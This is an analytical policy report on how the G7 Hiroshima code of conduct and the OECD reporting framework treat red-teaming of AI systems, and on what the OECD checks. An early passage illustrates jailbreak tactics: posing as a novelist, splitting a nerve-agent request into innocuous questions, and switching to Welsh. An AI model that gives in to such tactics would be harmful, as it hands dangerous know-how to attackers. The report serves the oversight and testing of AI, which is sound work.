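# Red-teaming in the G7 Hiroshima code of conduct and the OECD reporting framework

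## What are the Hiroshima code of conduct and the OECD reporting framework?

The Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems (the code) is a list of 11 voluntary actions for organisations that build the most capable AI systems. The G7, a group of large industrial democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), published it on 30 October 2023. The actions include testing AI systems, both with the developer's own staff and with independent outsiders, and the code lists red-teaming as one method. The reporting framework is a public questionnaire on how an organisation follows the code. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris that researches policy and sets common standards, has run it since February 2025 and publishes every completed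 questionnaire, or submission, in full.

### Red-teaming, benchmarks and audits

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make an AI system cause harm, misbehave or fail. For example, a tester might ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. If the chatbot refuses, the tester might pose as a novelist who needs a realistic scene, then split the request into innocent-looking chemistry questions, then repeat the request in Welsh. If any attempt gets a usable answer, the tester reports it, and the developer has a specific weakness to fix.

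The testers can be employees, hired specialists, members of the public or another AI model that generates thousands of attacks. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate AI's effects in the world, describes public exercises in which volunteers attack a system under controlled conditions and find things that experts miss. Red-teaming can therefore mean an afternoon's work by three engineers or a months-long campaign by outside biologists. An organisation that reports "we red-team our models" tells readers little unless it also says who did the work, on which system and for how long.

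A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, for instance 500 harmful requests and the percentage that the model refuses. Every model gets the same set, so the scores are easy to compare. But a benchmark covers only what its makers thought of, while a real attacker can change tactics after each refusal. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, adds that safety benchmarks usually test a model by itself, while a red team imitates real attacks on the whole product, including any filters, tools and data the company has connected to it. If a red team finds nothing, the system may be safe or the team may not have looked hard enough. The paper acknowledges that people in the field still disagree about how to run these exercises and that many doubt how well they work.

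An audit is an examination of the organisation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term for a third party's assessment of the safety and security practices at leading AI companies. An auditor might read the red team's reports, ask whether anyone fixed the vulnerabilities and find out who had the authority to delay a release, without ever prompting the model. An outside team that spends two weeks attacking one model is red-teaming it, not conducting an audit. A submission to the OECD is the organisation's own account of what it does, rather than an audit or a red-teaming exercise, and the OECD does not check the substance.

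### From the Hiroshima summit to version 2.0

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) began at the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, when generative AI was spreading fast. Over the following months it produced the Comprehensive Policy Framework. The OECD (2024) lists its contents as an OECD report on generative AI, guiding principles for everyone who works with AI and for developers of advanced systems in particular, the code of conduct, and joint projects. The code describes in more detail what a developer would do to follow the general principles. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, ministers adopted the whole package in December 2023, some weeks after the code came out.

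The code's 11 actions cover testing for risks during development, monitoring after release, public reporting, information-sharing, governance policies, security, the labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, work on global problems, technical standards and the handling of training data. The text in *Documents of Achievement*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes the code as voluntary guidance and a "living document" that the G7 will revise. It also describes the code as a stopgap for organisations to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". In the text, the G7 also promises to develop proposals for monitoring tools, so that organisations stay accountable for carrying out the actions.

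It took about 15 months to turn that promise into a questionnaire. Under Italy's 2024 presidency, the G7 members committed to a monitoring mechanism in the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024. The G7's working group on digital policy then asked the OECD to design one, and the leaders backed the plan in their Apulia summit communiqué. The OECD drafted questions that followed the 11 actions, with advice from companies, academics and civil-society groups, and tested them that summer.

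According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the pilot ran from 9 July to 6 September 2024 and involved 20 organisations from 10 countries: Canada, Denmark, Germany, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, the UK and the US. (Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process* gives the start date as 19 July.) The participants included large technology companies, developers of advanced systems, start-ups, universities and firms that sell AI compliance and auditing services. The G7 saw the results on 18 September. The follow-up tasks were mostly meant to make reporting less burdensome. They were to map other reporting schemes so that companies would not have to report the same information twice, trim the text, build a usable online form, and create a brand to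 identify the organisations that took part.

The OECD had hoped to publish the final version of the reporting framework before the end of 2024, but launched it on 7 February 2025, around the AI Action Summit in Paris. The framework has 39 questions in seven sections. At the launch, the OECD (2025) announced that thirteen companies had already pledged to answer them: Amazon, Anthropic, Fujitsu, Google, KDDI, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenAI, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, Salesforce and SoftBank. The first reports were due by 15 April 2025, and organisations could file at any time after that. All thirteen companies submitted reports, though Amazon's did not appear until 31 October.

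Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026, under the French G7 presidency, after another pilot with organisations from seven countries. It has a simpler form and separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that use or offer AI systems built on models they did not develop). The OECD (2026) said the main purpose was to make the framework more accessible to small and medium-sized firms.

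### Who may take part

According to Bogen and colleagues, an organisation can file a report only if it is based in an OECD member country, in a member country of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI, an intergovernmental forum), or in a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, a set of principles. Infosys, the Indian IT company, could file because India belongs to GPAI, though not to the OECD.

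The G7 wrote the code for developers of the most advanced AI systems, but the reporting framework was open from the start to organisations that develop or deploy advanced AI. The underlying definition of an AI system is also broad. It covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which includes a great deal of ordinary business software. The respondents therefore include a preparatory school in South Korea and a consultancy with fewer than ten employees, which answered the same questions as OpenAI.

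### How many submissions there were

Published sources give four different totals for the first round of reports. Each was correct on some date, as the publication dates on the OECD's running list show.

| Date of publication | New submissions | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February to 23 April 2025 | First batch | 19 |
| 28 May 2025 | TELUS Digital | 20 |
| 15 October to 18 November 2025 | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA | 24 |
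| 29 December 2025 | Infosys | 25 |

The figure of 19 comes from the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, which announced the first batch. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, dates that publication to April 2025, while Bogen and colleagues date it to the beginning of May. The OECD then analysed 20 submissions in a September 2025 working paper, *How are AI developers managing risks?*. The 2024 pilot also had 20 organisations, but they are a separate group. Bogen and colleagues stopped counting in late November, at 24, and *Unmitigated?* (2026), a paper on how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, cites the same figure.

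The OECD's deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, later gave a total of 25 reports for the first year when he presented version 2.0, according to Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, a French trade-press report that called the result modest given the G7's weight. The OECD's web page *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* wrongly describes all 25 reports as the subject of the 2025 working paper, since five of them arrived after the paper came out.

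### Who took part, and who did not

Bogen and colleagues give the best breakdown, which covers the 24 submissions they had. Two-thirds came from Japan (nine) and the United States (seven). Canada and Germany supplied two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea one each. A later submission from Infosys added India to the list. No organisation from France, Italy or the United Kingdom filed in the first round, although all three are G7 members. Italy had also overseen the design of the framework, and British organisations had joined the pilot.

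By the OECD's size classes, 18 of the 24 organisations were large enterprises (250 or more employees), three were medium-sized (50 to 249) and three were micro enterprises (fewer than ten). None had 10 to 49 employees, which is part of the background to version 2.0's concern with smaller companies.

The participants are harder to classify by role, because several have more than one. They included developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build), cloud providers, telecommunications operators, IT services firms, start-ups and research organisations. Bogen and colleagues therefore sorted the submissions by the perspective each organisation wrote from. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers; the other ten mixed the two or took some other approach. Thirteen submissions covered company-wide practice, ten combined that with material on particular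 models, and only one concentrated on specific models. Company-wide descriptions are awkward for red-teaming, because a red team attacks a particular system at a particular time, and such descriptions tend to omit both.

Submissions ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and their length is a poor guide to an organisation's importance or how much it tests. In Bogen and colleagues' table of submissions, Microsoft's is the longest and TELUS Digital's is second, at 43 pages. TELUS Digital marked several sections as not applicable, saying it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Anthropic, one of the few companies for which the G7 had most obviously written the code, filed 10 pages, while MGOIT, a Romanian micro enterprise, filed 22.

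Several large developers are missing from the first round. The OECD's list has no submission from Meta, whose Llama models anyone could download and adapt, from Elon Musk's xAI, from the French company Mistral AI, from the Canadian company Cohere or from any Chinese developer. According to Bogen and colleagues, fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that informed the framework's development submitted a report. A voluntary scheme attracts developers that expect to look good in it or have staff to spare, so the first round is a poor sample of AI developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon did take part, and most of what the framework has made public about red-teaming at the largest developers comes from those five.

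The second round has a different mix of organisations. By late November 2026, the OECD had listed 35 further reports, 31 of them dated 2 October. At least 15 of the 25 first-round participants had filed again, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Ten of the 35 reports came from French organisations, including the Paris transport operator RATP. Cohere had filed by then, but Mistral AI had not, although the OECD (2026) had named it in May among more than 50 organisations pledging to use the new version.

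## What does the code ask developers to do about red-teaming?

Every participant, from OpenAI to the Paris transport operator, reports against the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Most of its provisions on testing are in three of its 11 actions. Under Action 1, developers should test their systems and fix the problems they find. Action 2 covers weaknesses that appear after release, and Action 3 covers public reports, which should include red-teaming results. The word "red-teaming" occurs only twice in the document, and the G7 never defines it.

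### Testing under Action 1

The central sentence of Action 1 calls for "diverse internal and independent external testing measures", using "a combination of methods for evaluations, such as red-teaming". The developer should then apply "appropriate mitigation" to the risks and vulnerabilities it has identified. A developer that tests only with its own staff has done half of the required testing, and a "combination" means more than one method. Red-teaming is only an example, so a developer could satisfy the sentence without ever letting anyone attack the system. It could, for instance, run benchmarks in-house and pay a university to measure whether the model helps novices with laboratory work.

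In Action 1, "diverse" describes the measures, so a team of engineers with the same training could meet the requirement by using different techniques. In *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*, written for the civil-society group Connected by Data, Davies wanted the G7 to mention methods that involve affected communities in finding risks and designing fixes, but Action 1 does not mention them.

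Under the code, testing should take place "in secure environments". The G7 gives no reason, but a tester who asks for a weapon design may get one, and an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off is a target for theft. An isolated network with strict access controls would surely count as secure, and an engineer's laptop in a public place would not. Many companies test on ordinary cloud accounts, which fall somewhere in between.

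The code also asks developers to test at "several checkpoints throughout the AI lifecycle", in particular before release. It specifies no other checkpoints, but developers might test after the initial training, again after teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, and again after connecting it to tools such as a web browser.

Two further clauses concern records. Developers "should seek to enable traceability" for datasets, processes and decisions, which means keeping enough information for someone to reconstruct later how the system was developed. They should also document their testing and mitigation and keep technical documentation up to date. Neither clause requires them to show the records to anyone.

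Action 1 then lists seven groups of risks for developers to consider when they design tests:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including help for non-state actors
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- health and safety, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
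- harm to individuals, communities and society, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- chain reactions that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community

Developers "commit to devote attention" to these risks "as appropriate", which is weaker than committing to test for each of them. A company could meet this commitment by briefly discussing self-replication and concluding, without testing, that its model is too weak for it. Some of the risks are also hard to red-team. A biologist can spend an afternoon trying to extract dangerous instructions from a chatbot, but testers can't reproduce a city-wide chain reaction in a chat window.

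Under the code's preamble, organisations should follow all of these actions "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks". This is sensible, since a tool that sorts invoices does not need virologists to test it. But the developer judges the risk, and testing is one of the main ways to find out how large it is. A company that assumes its model is harmless can therefore justify light testing, which is unlikely to reveal that the assumption is wrong.

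### After release, and in public

Red-teaming before release misses some problems, so Action 2 asks developers to keep monitoring for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release. The G7 also encourages them "to consider, for example," helping third parties and users to report problems, "such as through" bounties, contests or prizes. In a bounty system, a company pays people who find and report flaws, including outsiders it has not picked. A company that considered a bounty and decided against it would still have followed this advice. Developers should also, "where appropriate", make their reporting channels accessible to a diverse set of people, and the G7 encourages them to keep records of reported incidents.

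Action 3 asks for a transparency report with every significant new release. The list of suggested contents, which begins with "for example", includes details of safety evaluations and the results of any red-teaming that helped the developer judge whether the system was ready to leave development. This does not obviously cover red-teaming done six months after launch, and a developer that did no red-teaming has no results to publish. Action 3 also does not specify how detailed the results should be, so a developer could publish a table of success rates for each type of attack or only the sentence "we found no critical issues".

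Developers may share more detail with selected organisations than they publish. Action 4 asks them to share evaluation reports, as appropriate, with other companies, governments, civil society and academics, while protecting intellectual property. A developer could therefore give a government the full account of a biological-weapons test and publish only a paragraph about it.

### Where the wording came from

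The G7 ministers' statement of 7 September 2023, which set out possible principles for developers, mentioned "appropriate safety measures" before deployment but not testing (G7, 2023). The sentence on internal and external testing had appeared by mid-October, in the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023). It is almost unchanged in the final version, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, and in the code.

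Much of the detail that the code adds to the principles has a precedent in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a set of commitments that seven US companies agreed to in July 2023. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, said that the US wanted the commitments to support the Hiroshima process. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, by Inflection AI, one of the seven companies, describes the code as building on them. Both texts follow the entry on cyber capabilities with nearly the same caveat about useful defensive applications. Action 1 of the code even refers to "organizations making these commitments", which is odd wording for voluntary guidance but would make sense if the drafters were working from a list of company pledges.

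| | White House, July 2023 | G7 draft and G7 final principles | G7 code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | The commitment itself | One example of a method | One example of a method |
| Outsiders | External red-teaming; independent domain experts | Independent external testing | Independent external testing |
| Timing | Major public releases of models beyond the industry frontier | Throughout the lifecycle | Several checkpoints, particularly before release |
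| Listed risks for testing | Five | None | Seven |
| Secure test environment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Bounties or prizes | Companies commit to them | Not mentioned | An option to consider |
| Published results | Results of adversarial testing | Not mentioned | Results of red-teaming, as an example |

The code is looser than the White House commitments on red-teaming and bounties, but it covers more of a system's life cycle and more risks. Its qualifier "as appropriate" has a parallel in the second version of those commitments. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (September 2023) limited the list of risks to those "relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", which is a better qualifier because it at least gives companies a basis for their judgement.

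The draft principles called for tests to help ensure "robustness, safety and security". The final text replaced "robustness" with "trustworthiness", which made the aim of testing vaguer. Trustworthiness is broader and much harder to measure than robustness, which a tester can check by, for example, rewording a request 200 times and seeing whether the model keeps refusing.

### Who counts as independent?

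Industry groups most disliked the phrase "independent external testing". SIIA (2023), the American trade association for software and information companies, commented on the draft six days before the code came out. It argued that such testing might suit certain high-risk uses but should not be the default for all advanced systems. It also asked for definitions of "lifecycle" and "traceability", and suggested existing ones the G7 could use. The code lists the stages of the lifecycle (design, development, deployment and use) but does not define traceability.

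BSA's *Comments on the Group of Seven Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles* (2023), from a software lobby whose members include Microsoft and Salesforce, went further and asked the G7 to delete the reference to "independent external" testing. BSA argued that employees who had not built a system could test it independently, without the risk to trade secrets that comes with outsiders. This argument has some merit, since a separate internal team can be tougher on a product than a friendly consultant. But BSA's request makes sense only if "independent external" means people outside the company. That is the natural reading, and under it even a separate internal team counts as internal testing.

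It is easy to establish that a tester works outside the company, but the code does not settle whether she is still independent if the developer pays her, chooses which attacks she may try, owns shares in her firm or can stop her from publishing. Nearly all professional testers work for pay, so a ban on payment would leave few of them. Control over the scope and the findings seems to me a more serious problem than payment, because it lets a developer steer a tester away from the weakest part of a system or suppress what she finds.

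The American commitments had a similar gap. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), an Associated Press report published by PBS, noted that the commitments called for some third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology.

The code also doesn't specify how much access external testers should have. Testers who get only the public chat window can try only what any customer can. Those given a version of the model without safety filters can find out what it would do if the filters failed, and those given internal documents can look for weak points that the company already suspects. All of these arrangements count as external testing, though they can produce very different findings.

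The code also sets no minimum amount of testing, in hours, people or attempts. The closest thing to a standard is that systems should not pose "unreasonable risks", which describes the desired outcome and leaves the developer to decide when it has tested enough.

The largest gap is that neither Action 1 nor Action 3 tells a developer to delay or cancel a release if the system fails red-teaming. Action 1 calls for mitigation, and Action 3 assumes that red-teaming helps to decide whether a system is fit to leave development. The closest provision is in the preamble, under which organisations should not develop or deploy advanced systems "in ways that" pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. The October draft had applied this to systems "that" pose such risks, so a sufficiently bad test result would have counted against the system itself. Under the final wording, a developer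 can reply that it will release the same system in a safer way, for instance only to vetted customers. That may be a good answer, but the code sets no threshold for "substantial" and appoints nobody to decide whether a risk meets it.

### Is the loose wording a mistake?

There is a reasonable case for leaving the testing methods unspecified. The code has to suit companies of very different sizes, in countries with different laws, and testing methods change quickly. The White House commitments described safety evaluation, including red-teaming, as still "an open area of scientific inquiry". If the G7 had required 1,000 hand-written attack prompts in October 2023, the rule would have made some sense for that year's chatbots but much less for systems that browse the web and run code. The code was also only a stopgap. Vera Jourova, then the European Commission's digital chief, described a code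 of conduct as a bridge until regulation was in place, according to Foo (2023) of Reuters.

Because the code lacks specificity, readers cannot tell what a company has promised. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, argue that this limits the code's practical usefulness, and they propose a glossary of agreed terms and a standard format for transparency reports. They also note that voluntary codes can be written into private contracts and influence decisions about liability. If a supplier promised "independent external testing in line with the Hiroshima code", its customer could dispute what testing that required. Shrishak (2023), in *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation*, raised a more basic objection for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, that people harmed by these systems cannot use non-binding principles to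 complain to a regulator or go to court.

I think changing technology is a convincing reason for the code not to specify methods, but a weak reason for it to leave out most other details. A definition of independence will not become obsolete as attack techniques improve, and neither will a request that developers state how much access outsiders had or what happened after a failed test. The G7 could have added all of these without telling anyone how to red-team.

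### A worked example: two days and one contractor

Suppose a company with 12 employees builds a chatbot that answers farmers' questions about pesticides. In the week before launch, two of its engineers spend two days trying to make the chatbot explain how to poison people. The company also pays a freelance security consultant, under a confidentiality agreement, to attack the chatbot through the ordinary chat window. Together they find five ways to get dangerous answers. The company blocks four of them, launches on schedule and announces that it "conducted internal and external red-teaming before release".

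The company has done some of what Action 1 describes. It tested internally, brought in someone from outside, tested before release, paid attention to a chemical risk and fixed most of what it found. But all the testing took place in one week, which is hard to describe as several checkpoints across the lifecycle. The company also relied entirely on red-teaming, so it did not use a "combination of methods". Its announcement contains no results, although Action 3 suggests publishing them.

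The company could answer each of these criticisms by saying its efforts were commensurate to the risks of a small product for farmers. A critic could reply that a chatbot with detailed knowledge of poisons is not low-risk. Both arguments use the code's own language, and the text doesn't provide a way to decide between them.

The code also does not settle whether the consultant counts as independent, since she works outside the company but it chose her, pays her and can keep her from talking. It also doesn't say whether the company's cloud account is a secure environment. Leaving the fifth weakness open might be "appropriate mitigation" if the answer it produces is standard in farming manuals, but it might otherwise be reckless. It is unclear whether the code is meant for this company, since the G7 addressed it to developers of "the most advanced AI systems" and set no technical threshold.

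If the company replaced the consultant with an unpaid university toxicologist who chose her own attacks, worked without the safety filters and could publish whatever she found, the external testing would be far stronger, but the company could issue exactly the same announcement.

### A checklist for a full answer

To tell those two cases apart, a reader needs details that the code implies but does not spell out. The eight items below turn the clauses of Actions 1 to 3 into things an organisation could report about its red-teaming, though the list is not the G7's. An organisation could report on all eight and still have tested badly, but outsiders would have something to judge.

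1. Internal testers: how many employees took part, what expertise they had and whether they had also built the system.
2. External testers and their independence: who they were, who chose and paid them, what access they had and whether they could publish.
3. Methods: whether people or programs carried out the attacks, how long the work lasted and what other kinds of test accompanied it.
4. Risks covered: which of the seven groups of risks the testers examined, and why they left out the others.
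5. Timing: which version of the system they attacked, at which stages of development, and whether testing continued after release.
6. Secure environment: where the tests took place and how the developer kept the model and any dangerous outputs from leaking.
7. Findings: which attacks worked, how often and how serious the consequences could have been, with dangerous details removed.
8. What was changed as a result: which weaknesses the developer fixed, whether anyone tested the fixes, what remained open and whether the findings affected the release.

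## How does the reporting framework ask about red-teaming, and what does the OECD check?

The first version of the reporting framework turned the code's 11 actions into 39 questions, six of which directly concern red-teaming. These six ask how an organisation tests, whether outside experts help and what it publishes, but none asks for the testers' findings in the submission itself. The OECD checks that the form is complete and the links work, but not whether the answers are true.

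### The questionnaire

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has seven sections: eight questions on identifying risks, eight on risk management and information security, five on public reporting, eight on governance and incidents, two on labelling AI-generated content, four on safety research and four on benefits to society. Organisations answer question 1d, on whether they use incident reports, with a yes or no, and the rest in open text. Bogen and colleagues note that the OECD set no page limit or format. On its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* page, the OECD estimates that the seven sections take three to four hours, depending on how easily the organisation can gather the information.

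Some of this design goes back to the 2024 pilot. The G7 Italian Presidency's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) summarises what the 20 participants wanted changed. Fourteen asked the OECD to merge repetitive questions, and 13 wanted more flexible formatting, such as bullet points and hyperlinks. Twelve wanted clearer instructions, with word limits and examples, and nine wanted explanations of vague terms such as "unreasonable risks". The final form allows links but has no word limits or sample answers. It also doesn't define "unreasonable risks", and Question 1a instead asks each organisation for its own definition.

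Developers also helped to shape the questions. According to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, the task force that informed the framework had 17 members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of the others were also companies, but they included two research institutes and the French non-profit SaferAI. The companies' involvement probably made the form more practical to fill in, but they had little reason to ask for questions that would embarrass them.

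### The questions that bear on red-teaming

The main question on red-teaming is 1c, which asks the organisation to "describe how your organization conducts testing (e.g., red-teaming)" to decide whether a model or system is fit to leave development. Red-teaming is only an example here, as it is in the code. The question also covers testing only up to the release decision. A company could report a red-team attack carried out six months after launch under 1b, on identifying risks throughout the lifecycle, or 2h, on dealing with vulnerabilities after deployment, though neither question mentions testing.

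Question 1f, on outsiders, begins, "Is external independent expertise leveraged for the identification, assessment, and evaluation of risks". If so, the organisation should explain how. The code calls for independent external *testing*, but "expertise" covers much more, including a law firm that reviews a list of risks or a professor who attends two advisory board meetings a year. A company could truthfully describe both at length without ever having let an outsider attack its model. The form also doesn't define "independent", so it leaves open the same questions as the code about payment, access and the right to publish.

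Question 2b asks how "testing measures inform actions to address identified risks". A company could reply that its testers found a way to extract bomb-making instructions in March, that engineers retrained the model and that the same attack failed in April. It could also reply that it ranks findings by severity and deals with the worst first. The second reply also answers the question, but nearly any software company could give it.

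Question 2c is better. It asks when testing takes place in secure environments, "if at all, and how", so respondents can at least answer "never".

Under question 1e, an organisation should state whether it uses quantitative or qualitative measures of risk, and with what caveats; whether a diverse set of people can report vulnerabilities and incidents to it; and whether it has "incentive programs", such as bug bounties, for people who disclose flaws responsibly. Answers to the first part could include success rates for different attacks, but the organisation need only say whether it uses such measures, not give the numbers.

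Only question 3a(iii) mentions red-teaming results. It asks which items on a list the organisation includes in its public documents, and one item is "results of red-teaming or other testing" carried out before a system leaves development. A company can therefore answer "all of the above" without giving any results in its submission. A reader who wants them has to find the right document and look for them there.

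Several of these questions have more than one part but only one text box. Question 1f, for example, covers both expertise and whether third parties can report risks, incidents or vulnerabilities. An organisation could fill the box with details of its reporting hotline and leave out the experts. Merging repetitive questions, as the pilot participants wanted, shortens a form but makes a missing answer harder to spot.

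The questionnaire also leaves out the code's list of risks. Action 1 names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves, but none of the 39 questions mentions either. Question 1a asks in general terms how the organisation classifies risks. A developer therefore doesn't have to disclose that it has never tested whether its models can help with biological weapons.

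Most of the questions concern what an organisation generally does rather than what it did to a named model. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 participants, mostly the employees who had drafted the answers. Many found the purpose of some questions unclear and did not know how much detail to give. Some could not tell whether the OECD wanted to hear about particular models or company-wide policies. A company-wide answer such as "we red-team before release" may be true of a company's main chatbot but not of its other products.

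### From the checklist to the questions

The table compares the eight-item checklist from the previous section with the closest questions in the reporting framework. The last column lists what an organisation could leave out and still have answered those questions.

| Checklist item | Nearest question | What the answer can omit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal testers | 1c | How many there were, what they knew, whether they had built the system |
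| 2. External testers and their independence | 1f | Whether outsiders attacked the system, who chose and paid them, their access, their right to publish |
| 3. Methods | 1c, and 1e on metrics | Whether people or programs made the attacks, how long they took, how many they tried |
| 4. Risks covered | 1a and 1b | Which of the code's seven groups of risks the testers examined, and why they skipped the rest |
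| 5. Timing | 1c, with 1b and 2h | Which version they attacked, at which stages, and whether they continued after release |
| 6. Secure environment | 2c | Little, if the organisation answers both "when" and "how" |
| 7. Findings | 3a(iii) | The findings |
| 8. What was changed as a result | 2b | Any particular fix, whether anyone retested it, what stayed open, whether the release changed |

Only item 6 has a closely matching question on the form. The question for item 7 is whether published results exist, and the one for item 8 is about the usual procedure. Items 7 and 8 would best help a reader judge whether the red-teaming was any good.

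In fairness to the OECD, red-teaming is one method in a code that also covers copyright, watermarks and the UN's development goals. If every question had eight parts, the form would have 312 parts, and few small companies would finish it. But unlike 1c, question 2g, on information security, has five numbered sub-questions, including how often the organisation reviews its security measures and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats.

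The small company from the previous section launched its pesticide chatbot with one known weakness still open. On the form, it could write that it conducts internal and external red-teaming before release (1c), engages independent security experts (1f), uses test results to decide which fixes come first (2b) and runs tests in an access-controlled cloud account (2c). Under 3a(iii), it could admit that it publishes no red-teaming results. These answers would all be true or at least defensible, but the open weakness would not appear in any of them. The company could have given the same answers to the first four questions if it had used the university toxicologist instead of the consultant.

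### What the OECD requires and checks

Each organisation vouches for its own submission. Under the rules on the OECD's transparency site, it must attest when it files that all the information is accurate and true to the best of its knowledge, which it does by ticking a single box on the questionnaire. It must answer every question and complete the framework at least once every 12 months, and the OECD may ask for a further submission in between. The OECD publishes all submissions in full, and organisations should leave out confidential or proprietary data.

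The final framework publishes everything it collects through the questionnaire, whereas the OECD kept the pilot answers secret so that participants would be candid. The G7 Italian Presidency reports that participants wanted different levels of disclosure, such as publishing only aggregate results. Four worried about revealing commercially sensitive material. Full publication is good for readers, but the framework has no confidential section where a developer could describe a dangerous attack that still works.

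After an organisation files, the OECD's Secretariat (its permanent staff) verifies three things:

- the organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction
- it has answered all the questions
- supporting materials, such as links, are accessible

The Secretariat "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". This was the policy from the start. Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025), a law firm's blog post from the month of the launch, already describes checks on completeness and links but not on substance.

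Even the completeness check is easy to pass. Bogen and colleagues found that several organisations marked multiple questions "not applicable", and the OECD published their reports. The OECD also accepts answers that consist only of a link. Anthropic (2025), for example, answered 1c with a reference to a section of its own website. A working link meets the third check whether it leads to a detailed account of red-teaming or to a page of general principles. The company can also rewrite the linked page later without changing the submission's date.

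The OECD can go further and request "additional non-public supporting information", which could in principle include a red team's internal report. It does not explain in the rules when it would request such information, or what it would do with the report, given that it has ruled out assessing the substance.

### Listing and delisting

Organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire go on a public list called the HAIP Brand, with their names, logos and reports. Under the rules, a listing neither endorses an organisation's practices or AI systems nor certifies that it complies with the code. The OECD also states in a disclaimer that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework. A customer who sees a supplier's logo on an OECD web page may well assume that the OECD has endorsed or certified the supplier.

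The OECD may remove an organisation from the list on any of four grounds:

- it was not based in an eligible jurisdiction
- it has gone more than a year without completing the framework
- it did not respond in time to a request for a further submission
- it acted in a way that is "not in line with its submission", or gave information that was not accurate and true to the best of its knowledge

Only the last ground for delisting applies to red-teaming. If a company reported that outside experts attack every major model before release, and then released one that no outsider had tested, the OECD could delist the company. But the Secretariat doesn't check the substance of reports, so someone else would have to discover the discrepancy, and the rules don't specify an investigator, complaints procedure or standard of proof. The rules also favor vague answers, because a claim that outsiders test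 every major model can be shown to be false, while almost no conduct could contradict a claim that a company "uses red-teaming where appropriate".

There is no known case of a delisting on any ground, and the OECD seems to have treated the yearly deadline gently. It had published the first 19 reports by 23 April 2025, so those organisations were due to file again by late April 2026. On 4 May 2026 there were still 25 reporting organisations, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a web page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group. Yet 31 of the 35 second-round reports carry the date 2 October 2026. Unless the OECD was holding renewals that it had not yet published, at least 15 of the first 19 organisations were overdue that May. (CAIDP counted published reports, not logos on the brand list, so its figure is not conclusive.)

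The OECD may have been lenient because it was about to replace the questionnaire, and insisting on the old one would have been odd. Its statements about renewal also differ. The rules require a new report every 12 months, but at the launch in February 2025 the OECD wrote only that organisations were "welcome to update their reports annually".

### Why are the checks so light?

A voluntary scheme has to attract participants, and a quick form attracts more of them than an inspection would. The OECD's *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future* promotes easy online submission, less duplicate reporting and the sharing of good practice. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* also lists "peer learning" among the aims. The idea is that a small firm can read how Microsoft organises its testing and copy the parts it can afford. But to verify even one sentence about red-teaming a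 frontier model, the OECD would need staff who understand the tests, access to internal records and some way to deal with a company that refused to cooperate.

Business at OECD, which represents employers at the OECD, supported reporting "on a voluntary basis at the discretion of individual organizations" in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025). When Ema and colleagues showed a sample ranking of submissions at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, some participants objected strongly. Slides by Ema Lab, University of Tokyo (2025), record a preference for keeping the process "voluntary and non-evaluative". Ema and colleagues concluded that simple rankings could drive companies away, that the framework should give "credit for transparency efforts", and that external audits might work better under a separate scheme.

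Unsurprisingly, people who had just written their companies' answers did not want anyone to grade them. Their warning still matters, because a company that dislikes its score can stop reporting. But the OECD could in theory check facts without ranking companies. For example, it could confirm that an outside team tested a model in March without judging whether the testing was better than a competitor's.

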